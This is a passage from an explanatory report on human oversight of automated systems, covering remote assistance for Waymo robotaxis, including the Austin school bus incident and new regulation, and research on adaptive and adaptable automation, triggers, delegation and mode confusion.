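Waymo responded mainly by changing when its cars request human help. It announced that it would send them information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This makes sense because a single outage had led to a separate request at each intersection, and the software already had a rule to treat dark intersections as four-way stops. But the change also removes some human checks, and the rule is wrong where a police officer is waving traffic through. Waymo would do well to have its cars keep requesting help at those intersections.

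### The Austin school bus

Three weeks later, a remote agent gave the wrong answer to a query from a car. The account below comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The street has no central divider, so the rule applied to traffic in both directions.

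An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

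The report gives no sign that the agent was overloaded or answered late, and it doesn't describe what the agent could see or for how long they looked. So the case is poor evidence that Waymo had too few staff, and a second, idle agent would not have changed the answer.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean the agent rejected either one. Two separate questions would have let the software distinguish an agent who doubted there was a school bus from one who had overlooked the lights.

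More importantly, the two possible mistakes have very different costs. A wrong "Yes" delays an empty car for a minute. A wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. Suppose the car's software was 90 per cent sure that the signals were active, and that agents give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time. The chance that the signals are active despite a "No" is

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 16 per cent

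A single "No" from a fairly reliable agent is not enough reason to drive on. If a second agent also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent, provided that their mistakes were independent. Two people looking at the same unclear picture might well make the same mistake. Even so, requiring a second opinion only for the dangerous answer would add little work.

The software could also have kept the car stopped, since its own evidence contradicted the agent's answer. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but this car stopped correctly and then accepted a wrong answer.

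The Austin school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, including one two days after this incident. Federal regulators had opened an evaluation in October 2025, and in December Waymo notified them of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026.

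### Disclosure and regulation

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, published his findings on remote assistance on 31 March 2026. The findings are his office's, not a Senate committee's, and are based on the companies' answers to 14 questions. Besides the refusal to disclose how often staff intervene, his office found that delays varied across companies and that each seemed to set its own safety limit. Waymo was the only company that used agents overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no American driving licence. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubted this because of the Austin case.

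Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was preparing a bill to cover where agents work, their qualifications, delays and reporting. The frequency of requests is the most useful of the missing facts, because no outsider can estimate workload without it. Agents' location seems less important, since the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan.

California has gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. A Senate analysis of an earlier version, in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, described a minimum of one remote assistant or remote driver for every three driverless taxis. A company with 3,000 taxis in the state would have needed 1,000 people, regardless of how many cars needed help.

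Legal 500's summary of the signed law, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), lists no such ratio. It describes a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Planning for the peak is the right lesson from the blackout, but a network that can carry 500 sessions is of limited use if only 70 people are there to answer.

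The law also covers failures of remote help. Companies must send technicians who can move or tow a car that is blocking traffic, and must tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a fleet-wide failure. If a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, a city or county can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The earlier version applied similar rules to remote assistants, but the summary of the signed law mentions only drivers, so Waymo can probably keep its overseas agents.

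## Adaptive automation: changing the division of tasks during the work

In adaptive automation, software takes over some of an operator's work while she is overloaded. This lowers the peak workload, which reduces the need to staff for the busiest hour and leave people idle for the rest of the day. The software can also give work to an idle operator to keep her alert. Because the system starts each change, it has to estimate how well she is coping, which is the main difficulty.

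### The adaptive loop

Suppose the operator supervises seven inspection drones. Besides helping drones that have lost a tower, she replans their routes when wind or a low battery makes the old plan unworkable. The company wants software to do the replanning whenever she is overloaded. While the drones are flying, the software repeats these steps:

1. **Measure.** It counts the drones waiting for help and records how long she took to answer the latest calls.
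2. **Estimate the need.** It turns these figures into a workload index, which runs from 0 when she is idle to 1 when she has no capacity left.
3. **Decide.** It compares the index with a threshold.
4. **Switch.** If the index is too high, it takes over the route planning.
5. **Inform.** Her screen shows that the software is now planning the routes, and why.
6. **Measure again.** It checks whether the index has fallen, and returns the planning to her once she can cope.

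The designer also has to choose how much work to move. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared moving a whole function to the machine with moving part of it. For instance, the drone software might replan routes only for drones that are low on battery.

Informing the operator matters most when the software gives work back. If she misses the message, she will think the software is still planning the routes, and nobody will be planning them. To guard against this, the software can keep planning until she confirms that she has taken over. In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods warned that people might find adaptive systems unpredictable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, fear that this unpredictability could damage situation awareness. They add that several simulator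 studies suggest otherwise, but they aren't sure the results would hold in practice.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A workload index fluctuates from minute to minute, so with a single threshold of 0.8, the software would repeatedly take over the planning and return it whenever the index hovered around that value. Frequent adjustments disrupt operators and worsen their performance, according to a study reviewed in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023).

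Engineers prevent rapid switching by using two thresholds, an arrangement called *hysteresis*. For example, the software might take over route planning when the index rises above 0.8 and return it only when the index falls below 0.6. Thermostats use the same method to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

| Minute | Workload index | Who plans, with one threshold (0.8) | Who plans, with two (0.8 and 0.6) |
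|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Operator | Operator |
| 2 | 0.82 | Software | Software |
| 3 | 0.78 | Operator | Software |
| 4 | 0.81 | Software | Software |
| 5 | 0.79 | Operator | Software |
| 6 | 0.83 | Software | Software |
| 7 | 0.66 | Operator | Software |
| 8 | 0.58 | Operator | Operator |
| 9 | 0.63 | Operator | Operator |

With one threshold, the planning changes hands six times in nine minutes. With two, it changes hands twice.

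The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the drop in the operator's index when the software takes over a task. If route planning adds 0.15 to the index, taking it over lowers an index of 0.82 to 0.67, and the software keeps the task until the wind drops. If planning adds 0.25, the index falls to 0.57 and the software immediately returns the task, which pushes the index back up to 0.82 and restarts the cycle. A wider gap prevents this, but the software then sometimes keeps the planning when the operator could easily manage it herself.

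### What can trigger a change

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five types of trigger for changing the division of tasks: critical events, the operator's performance, her bodily signals, models of her workload, and combinations of these.

An event is the simplest trigger because the software doesn't have to measure the operator. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, give the example of a hostile missile that comes within a set distance of a ship before the crew has engaged it. The inspection company could use a drone having only just enough battery to get home. An event trigger reacts as soon as the event occurs, but designers have to think of the event beforehand. It also ignores how the operator is doing, so if the trigger were a gust, the software would take over route planning even if she was coping well. De Greef and Arciszewski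 use events to catch what an operator misses when she isn't overloaded, and rely on other triggers to relieve overload.

Performance is closer to what the company cares about, but it is slow to measure. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the delay at tens of seconds to many minutes. Seven drones that each need help every ten minutes produce a call about every 86 seconds. Suppose the software takes over when the operator answers fewer than half of recent calls within a minute, and her true rate of answering that quickly is 60 per cent. If the software uses the last five calls, it will wrongly put her below half 32 per cent of the time. Using the last 20 lowers this to 13 per cent, but 20 calls take almost half an hour, which is longer than the gust lasts.

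Many experimenters get more data on workload by adding a secondary task. This works in the laboratory, but real operators shouldn't have to do extra work just so their workload can be measured. De Greef and Arciszewski found a better method for warships. The crew and the computer each classify every ship and aircraft nearby, and the system counts the cases where they differ. A growing number of differences suggests that the operator has fallen behind. They also use reaction times, but these vary too widely to be a good trigger on their own.

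Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity give continuous readings, so the software doesn't have to wait for the next call. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think these readings could in principle trigger changes rapidly, while de Greef and Arciszewski object that the body reacts only after the load has risen. Both can be right, since a reading that lags by several seconds is still quicker than counting missed calls. A more serious problem is that people under pressure often try harder, so their bodies show a high load while their work remains good. The software may then take work away from someone who doesn't need help. Sensors that work in a quiet room may also fail on an operator who is moving outdoors.

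Models estimate the operator's workload from the situation instead of from the person. De Greef and Arciszewski use Mark Neerincx's model, which has three inputs: how much of the time the operator is busy, how complex the information is, and how often she switches between tasks. A model can predict an overload before it begins, for example when a forecast shows a gust ten minutes away. But it gives the same estimate for a beginner and an expert facing the same seven drones, and for the same operator at the start and end of a shift.

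De Greef and Arciszewski tested their model by having 18 students identify ships and aircraft around a simulated warship. Three scenarios contained 9, 19 and 34 of them, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and it rose significantly from each scenario to the next. This is unsurprising given how different the scenarios were. A useful trigger has to detect much smaller differences, such as between 19 aircraft and 23.

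### How often an overload signal is right

Even a fairly accurate detector will raise many false alarms if overload is uncommon. Suppose the operator is overloaded 20 per cent of the time. The detector has a sensitivity of 85 per cent, so it signals overload in 85 per cent of the checks made when she is overloaded. Its specificity is also 85 per cent, so it stays silent in 85 per cent of the checks made when she isn't. In 1,000 checks, this gives:

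| | Detector signals overload | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is overloaded | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| She is not | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| **Total** | **290** | **710** | **1,000** |

Only 170 of the 290 signals, or 59 per cent, are right. If she were overloaded only 5 per cent of the time, the figure would fall to 23 per cent.

Whether 59 per cent is good enough depends on which task the software takes over. If the software plans routes about as well as she does, a false alarm does little more than distract her for a moment. It does much more harm if the task is reading difficult photographs, which the software does worse. A designer can therefore tolerate a poor detector if the software takes over only tasks it does well.

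Combining two signals makes false alarms rarer. If the software acts only when two equally accurate detectors agree, and their errors are independent, 89 per cent of its interventions will be justified, but it will also miss 28 per cent of the overloaded moments instead of 15 per cent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two readings from the same heart monitor will often be wrong together. Whatever raised the operator's pulse during the first reading, such as a flight of stairs, is probably still raising it during the second. A heart monitor and a count of waiting drones are less likely to share an error.

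De Greef and Arciszewski tested a combined approach on four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. The triggers relied mainly on performance and less on the model. The participants worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes, with and without adaptive automation. They performed clearly better with it, but their ratings of workload and trust didn't differ. With eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in either rating.

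### Relieving a busy operator

Brian Hilburn and colleagues tested an event trigger in 1997 on military air traffic controllers, who had a computer aid for choosing the paths of descending aircraft. The aid was always on in one condition, and in another it came on only when traffic exceeded a set density. Pupil size and heart rate variability indicated a lower workload with the triggered aid. This is a stronger result than a comparison with no aid would give, because the controllers' workload was lower with less automation. Perhaps checking the aid's suggestions took more effort than it saved when traffic was light.

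Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser used performance as the trigger in a simulated reconnaissance mission, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe. Each participant identified targets in pictures from a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages, and watched a map for symbols that changed. Noticing these changes served as a running measure of situation awareness. There were three conditions:

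- The participant identified all the targets by hand.
- Software took over target identification partway through the mission, whoever the participant was.
- Software took it over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

Before the automation started, people noticed about the same number of changes in every condition. Afterwards, they noticed more with either form of automation than without, and the most with the adaptive form. Answers to questions about the threat from enemy units showed the same pattern. Workload ratings were lower in both automated conditions than in the manual one.

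The advantage of the adaptive form over the fixed one is hard to explain. The software gave the same help in both conditions, except that under the adaptive rule it withheld help from people who were already doing well. That should reduce unnecessary automation, but it's unclear why it should raise the average score, unless unneeded help gets in the way. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had also given some people help at random.

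Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell made such a comparison in 2007. Their participants supervised simulated drones while a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, estimated their workload from bodily signals. Performance improved more when participants got help while their estimated workload was high than when they got it at random times. It improved further when the researchers set the level of difficulty that triggered the help for each person instead of using a group average. If that holds for other jobs, the inspection company would have to calibrate its software for every operator it hires, and probably again as she gains experience.

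De Visser and Parasuraman studied adaptive help again in 2011, with people working with robots. According to Johnson's review of the field, *Teaming With Technology* (2025), participants rated their workload lower with adaptive help than with fixed help or none, and they trusted the robots more by the end. Johnson attributes the trust to the software helping only when people were busy.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both how much the computer did and when it did it. According to Johnson's summary, performance on the main task depended mostly on how much the computer did. Periods of automation freed people's attention, which helped them with a second task, monitoring. The computer took over on a schedule rather than in response to the participants' state, so the experiment is evidence for changing the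 division of tasks but not for any particular trigger.

### Giving work back to an idle one

Doing the job by hand for a while might also counter complacency. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute sessions, with much the same simulated cockpit work as in the 1993 experiment on complacency. Participants again did two tasks by hand while monitoring the engine automation for failures.

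One group took over the engine task from the automation for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, participants did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. A control group never did the engine task manually. All three groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, both groups that had done the task manually detected significantly more.

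The experiment provides good evidence for returning work to people, but weaker evidence for measuring their attention first, because the scheduled handover also improved monitoring. Measuring mainly spares people who are already attentive from having to take over the task. The company could therefore start with scheduled handovers, which need no sensors and raise no false alarms. For ten minutes in each shift, its operator might track the motor readings herself while the automatic monitor runs silently as a backup. It is uncertain how often she would need to repeat this, because the experiment followed people for only 40 minutes afterwards.

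*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, gives similar advice, based partly on a simulated lunar landing. In that simulation, people detected failures more accurately when failures were more frequent, whatever the level of automation. This result supports showing people more failures, but it is only indirect evidence for having them do the task by hand.

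### Estimating awareness from bodily signals

Most triggers are based on workload, which is a poor guide to situation awareness. SAGAT, which measures awareness, can't be used in a real flight, so Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, asked whether sensors could estimate it instead.

The researchers had 31 people do simplified piloting tasks for 24 minutes while wearing sensors that recorded brain activity, blood flow in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The simulation froze twelve times, at intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At each freeze, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to some of the data and tested how well it predicted the scores in the rest.

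They report accuracy as Q², which compares the model with simply guessing the average score every time:

Q² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

Q² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average. For the total awareness score, Q² was 0.36, so if guessing the average is typically off by 10 points, the model is typically off by 8. For the separate levels, Q² was 0.14 for perceiving what is happening, 0.00 for understanding it and 0.26 for projecting what comes next.

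The researchers conclude that the signals carry useful information about all three levels, because their models predicted better than models fitted to shuffled scores. That conclusion is generous for understanding, where the model did no better than guessing the average. The drone operator also needs understanding to recognise a weak motor. The work still improves on earlier studies, which mostly sorted people into high and low awareness or used simpler tasks. Brain activity and eye movements were the most useful signals, and a smaller set of sensors predicted about as well as the full one.

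With an awareness trigger, it also isn't clear whether the system should add or remove automation, a problem that workload triggers mostly avoid. Smith and colleagues suggest that a system might gradually remove automation as awareness falls, to draw the person back in. But if awareness becomes critically low, the system may have to take tasks over because the person is about to make mistakes. If it misjudges their awareness, it could hand a task to someone who can't cope with it. This would probably happen often, because the errors in estimating awareness are only a fifth smaller than those from guessing.

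### What the reviews conclude

Johnson's meta-analysis combines 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. The effects are in *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation does better than one without it, assuming that scores follow bell curves.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95 per cent interval | Chance of doing better |
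|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety measures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |

The safety measures are mostly situation awareness scores and responses to failures. Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, followed by triggers based on events, while triggers based on performance produced the smallest and least consistent gains. Operators may resent software that steps in as soon as they make a small mistake they could have corrected.

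These numbers deserve less trust than their format suggests. Johnson gives them as approximate, and every interval extends exactly 0.25 either side of its average, which would be unlikely if they were precise results from different sets of studies. Johnson promises statistics on how much results vary between the studies but doesn't report them, and gives no effect sizes for the separate triggers. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the calculation. Its reference for Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper has the wrong title and journal.

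The comparison is also hard to interpret because Johnson pools studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual work. An improvement over manual work may only show that automation helps, and a fixed system could have helped too. The analysis also includes studies in which the person started the changes, so it can't isolate the effect of having the system start them.

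Saghafian and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that it wasn't yet possible to say how effective adaptive automation is across all contexts. They narrowed 14,001 records on automation and remote operation to 14 studies of adaptive automation, six of them from the car industry and five from aerospace. Performance tended to be better and workload lower with adaptive automation, although a few studies found no significant difference in performance. Adaptive automation dealt well with faults that its designers had planned for, but people did better with unexpected ones.

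The Army review found few papers that tested adaptive automation. From 2,555 records on aviation and related terms, Vogl and colleagues read 133 papers in full and kept only 13 that applied it. Most of the rest were reviews, design specifications or papers that only mentioned the possibility. Some of the 13 don't seem to change who does what during the work. One tested checklists in a pilot's augmented-reality headset, and another tested the usability of a screen for managing fleets of aircraft. The review ends with ten recommendations, such as adjusting tasks to the pilot's mental state and always allowing manual control. These rest on the reviewers' own judgement, so they are better read as informed advice than as findings.

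The three reviews found effects in the same direction, and the better experiments support their findings. I am fairly confident that well-timed help lowers workload during busy periods, and less confident that it improves safety.

There is almost no evidence on whether adaptive automation preserves people's skills by returning work to them, as it is supposed to. None of the studies in Johnson's analysis measured skill over the long term. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive automation. The timing of the help may be part of the problem. If the software always takes over route planning when the wind picks up, the drone operator will practise it only on calm days. The first time the software fails in a gust, she will have to plan routes under pressure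 with no experience of doing so.

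## Who decides when the division of tasks changes

If software takes over route planning whenever the wind picks up, the operator no longer chooses when to get help. She could keep that choice by pressing a button when she wants the software to plan (adaptable automation), or the software could propose the change and let her accept or veto it. The arrangements differ most when she does nothing: the software takes over in the first, she keeps planning in the second, and the outcome in the third depends on whether the change needs her approval or goes ahead unless she vetoes it.

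### The same gust under each arrangement

Suppose a gust hits the seven drones and their routes need replanning. The system can either wait for the operator to approve its proposal or carry it out after 20 seconds unless she cancels.

| | She is overloaded | She is distracted by a phone call | She wrongly thinks the gust has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The software switches** | It takes over the planning | It takes over, but she may not notice | It takes over anyway |
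| **She switches** | She gets help only if she finds time to ask | She doesn't ask | She keeps the planning and falls behind |
| **It proposes, she approves** | She has one more message to answer | Nothing changes until she looks up | She declines |
| **It proposes, she can veto** | It takes over after 20 seconds | It takes over after 20 seconds, but she may not notice | She vetoes |

The software may wrongly estimate that the operator is overloaded. Asking for her approval then takes only a moment of her attention, whereas reassigning tasks without asking takes work from someone who was coping.

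Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared three of these defaults in 2001 by simulating a nuclear plant emergency in which a steam generator tube burst. According to Inagaki, the work took the least time on average when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it (level 6). The operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted first and informed her afterwards (level 7). Waiting for approval (level 5) was best on neither measure. The study also simulated the operators, so the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how reliable operators are.

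A system that switches by itself can take over work from a distracted person, or give her work to regain her attention. In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, 31 people steered a simulated car and sometimes had to change a CD. They stayed closer to the middle of the lane when automation steered during the distraction than when they always steered themselves. Their largest errors were bigger when the automation handed them the steering at those moments than when it took over. It is therefore safer to give an inattentive person work as a routine exercise in a quiet period than in response to the distraction.

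### Why the operator should decide

Charles Billings and David Woods warned that adaptive systems could be unpredictable and held that a person should always have final authority over automation. A drone operator who presses a button to hand route planning to the software knows that it is now planning the routes, and why. If the software takes over by itself, she has to know what triggers the switch and whether those conditions are met. Suppose it takes over when five drones are waiting but doesn't count those that are hovering safely. If she sees five waiting and some are hovering safely, she expects help and doesn't get it.

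The software that triggers a change in the division of tasks can also fail, so the operator may have to monitor it on top of her other work. Even when the software works, detecting a change in the operator's condition doesn't establish that automation should intervene, as Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*.

An operator who manages the division of tasks also has a reason to keep following the work. It is hard to hold her responsible for a crash if the software took route planning away from her a minute earlier. Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, argues for giving the operator this authority and wants researchers to study efficient interfaces for exercising it. Her review found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation, according to Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski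 (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*.

### Why she may not ask for help

William Rouse, who helped to develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, made the main objection in 1988. He argued that people have the least attention to spare for instructing an aid when they most need its help. If the operator had time to set up the route planner, she probably had time to plan the routes herself.

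Some experiments support him. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found in 1993 that tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. A year later, Harris and others found that letting people control the switch might help less than automatic switching when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, as it does in a gust.

Managing the automation also adds work. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people track a target while managing resources and watching for failures. In one experiment, brain signals switched the tracking between manual and automatic, and in the other, people switched it themselves. Those who switched it themselves managed resources less well and rated their workload higher, though other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

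People may also leave the settings alone. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 people could choose from up to six levels of automation. About 95 per cent had a preferred level, usually an intermediate one, that they used more than half the time. Most rarely switched, and when they did, they usually made small changes. That may have been sensible, since an intermediate level can suit most conditions. But a company that buys adaptable automation to handle sudden changes in conditions may end up with a nearly fixed division of tasks.

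### Direct comparisons

In 2012, Juergen Sauer and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons. They assigned 36 people to three versions of a simulated, highly automated industrial process. The level of automation was chosen by the operator in the first version, changed in response to events in the second, and changed in response to the operator's performance in the third. After three hours of training, everyone worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise, which was used to create stress.

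No version had a clear advantage in performance, but with about 12 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. People who chose the level themselves managed the system more actively and reported more confidence. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either other group, even though the design was meant to relieve them.

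Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011) also tested how much to press operators to choose a level of automation. In *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*, they gave 60 people a free, prompted or forced choice. All three arrangements reduced the harm done by noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. So people can ask for more automation under stress, at least when the stress is steady and they have had four hours of training. Forced choice had a marginal advantage, which suggests that occasionally asking operators to choose may be worth the interruption.

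Calhoun had earlier studied the question with Kidwell and others in a 2012 paper. According to Berretta and colleagues' summary of that paper, giving operators control over the level of automation can reduce complacency and improve performance and confidence, but it can also add workload. Kidwell and his co-authors therefore thought a system that rebalanced the work automatically might be more effective. Calhoun's later paper favoured operator control.

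Berretta and colleagues compared three groups, 27 people in all, who assembled gearboxes with a robot. The robot's speed was fixed, changed automatically as the person came closer, or changed when the person pressed buttons. The group with automatic changes worked fastest and reported being the most absorbed in the task. The group with buttons reported more autonomy and higher demands. No arrangement was consistently better, but a study with so few people was unlikely to find one that was.

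Operators who decide when the division of tasks changes tend to feel more confident and more involved, but they often have more work. It is unclear whether they also perform better. An interface that makes the choice quicker would weaken the main objection to letting operators decide.

### Delegating by plays

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed such an interface. They borrowed the idea from American football, where a team rehearses plans in advance and the quarterback starts one by calling its name. In their design, a **play** is a named plan that the person and the software both know. *Playbook*, as they called it, would let the drone operator delegate an inspection like this:

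1. She calls "Inspect" and enters towers 40 to 60.
2. The software breaks the play into smaller tasks, such as flying to each tower, photographing it and returning.
3. It fills in everything she has left open, including the order of the towers and the battery level for turning back.
4. She can add a limit, such as staying north of the road, or set a step herself, such as two passes over tower 52.
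5. The software checks whether the plan is possible. It then flies the plan or reports what stands in the way.

She can give as much detail as she has time for. On a calm morning she might adjust every tower. In a gust, when replanning seven routes by hand would take her minutes, she could call "Shelter", a play she prepared earlier, and all seven drones would fly to safe places to wait.

*Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Design*, a NASA literature review, covers this "delegation-type" automation as a main topic. In 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and others tested a simple version in which people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. People did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although this raised their workload ratings slightly. This is good evidence for letting people choose how much detail to give, but the game was a much smaller problem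 than a day's inspection work.

Plays still depend on the operator noticing the gust and calling the right play. She could avoid having to notice it by authorising "Shelter" in advance for any wind above a set speed. The software would then start the play, but under a rule that she had chosen and could remember. She still needs manual control for situations that nobody foresaw, because no play helps with those.

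### When seconds matter

Some decisions leave no time even to delegate the task to the automation. Inagaki's example is an engine that fails while an airliner is accelerating for take-off. The crew has calculated a decision speed, V1. Below V1 the pilot should stop, and from V1 onwards he should take off and then make an emergency landing. He has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

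Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the loss when the computer does. A much simpler version shows how the answer can change with speed. Suppose the computer stops the aircraft at every alert, while the pilot recognises every false alert but sometimes reacts too late. Then:

computer's expected loss = (1 − p) × N

pilot's expected loss = p × h × L

Here p is the chance that the alert is true, N is the loss from a needless stop, h is the chance that the pilot stops too late after a true alert, and L is the loss from stopping too late. In this example, p = 0.9 and L = 100. Far below V1, a needless stop does little harm (N = 1) and the pilot has time to check the alert (h = 0). The computer's expected loss is 0.1 and the pilot's is 0, so the pilot should decide. Just below V1, a needless stop is riskier (N = 20), but the pilot stops too late after one true alert in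 ten (h = 0.1). The computer's expected loss is now 2 and the pilot's is 9, so the computer should decide.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for letting the computer decide depends on how reliable the alerts are. If only half the alerts were true, the computer's expected loss just below V1 would be 10 and the pilot's would be 5. With these costs, the computer should decide only if more than two-thirds of the alerts are true.

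Inagaki's fuller model also includes a pilot who may misread the situation or hesitate. He concluded that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it almost at V1 if the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation. Leaving the decision with the pilot throughout would require a better display. An "Engine failure" warning means the pilot should stop before V1 but continue after it, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. In a 1999 experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between pilot and computer did.

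The argument is convincing for a decision with two options, a known deadline and a reliable sensor. Combat aircraft have used a similar arrangement to avoid hitting the ground. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, and flies the manoeuvre itself only if the pilot doesn't respond. A motor failure above a road calls for the same kind of decision, so the drone's software should probably start the emergency landing by itself. Replanning routes in a gust is different, because the operator has minutes to choose among many possible plans.

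### Mode confusion

After a switch, the operator can be wrong about who is doing what, no matter who started it. The characteristic failure is **mode confusion**, in which a person acts as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in the early 1990s. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that made it descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, that is about four times as steep. The cockpit displays showed clues to the difference, but the pilots missed them.

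At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. When he pushed the nose down to land, the autopilot countered by pulling it up, and the aircraft crashed. A label showing the mode would not have been enough, because he also needed to know how to cancel it.

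In both cases the pilots had set the mode themselves. When software changes modes by itself, people can also lose track because they may have no action of their own to remember. Inagaki suggests that designers pair each state of the automation with each state the person might believe it is in, and work out what could follow from every mismatch. If the software is planning routes and the operator thinks that she is doing it, they may send the same drone conflicting instructions. If she thinks the software is planning routes when that job is hers, the drones have no planner.

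### What to tell the operator at a switch

The message shown when tasks switch should therefore state who now does what, why, and how to reverse the change. For example, it could read, "Software now plans all seven routes. Five drones are waiting. Press PLAN to take routes back." The first sentence should stay on the screen because the operator may be on the phone when the message appears. According to a review by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, pilots also need to know what the system will do next, as well as what it is doing now. The drone software could show that it will return the planning to the operator when fewer than two drones are waiting.

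Explaining more has drawbacks, and letting operators choose the amount may not help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied people who controlled uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. People generally use such advice more accurately when they see more of the reasons behind it, but choosing how much to see made participants no more accurate than a fixed setting did. The company should therefore test a good standard message before adding a settings menu.

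The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has some guidance for its staff on reviewing adaptive automation and its design process. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) assessed this guidance in *Adaptive Automation*, a research report for the commission that is not regulatory guidance. They found that standards allow adaptive automation but contain relatively few guidelines on allocating functions or designing the details. In the experiments they reviewed, adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. More limited research suggested that it also helped operators recognise failures and recover.

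O'Hara and Higgins also found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. A colleague handing route planning back to the operator would wait for her to finish her call, unless a drone was in danger, and would make sure she had heard. Software that already keeps the task until she confirms can also delay messages that aren't urgent.

Their report also describes a limit to reversing a switch. Modern plants have automatic functions that no person was ever expected to perform, so a "take back" button for one of them would lead someone to take over a task they can't do. The drone's autopilot adjusts the motors many times a second to keep it level, which the operator can't do by hand, so her screen should offer her only tasks that she can do. The company can check the rest of the design in a simulator by freezing the screen shortly after a switch, as SAGAT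 does, and asking her who is planning the routes and how she would change that.

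## Decision support: leaving the choice with the person

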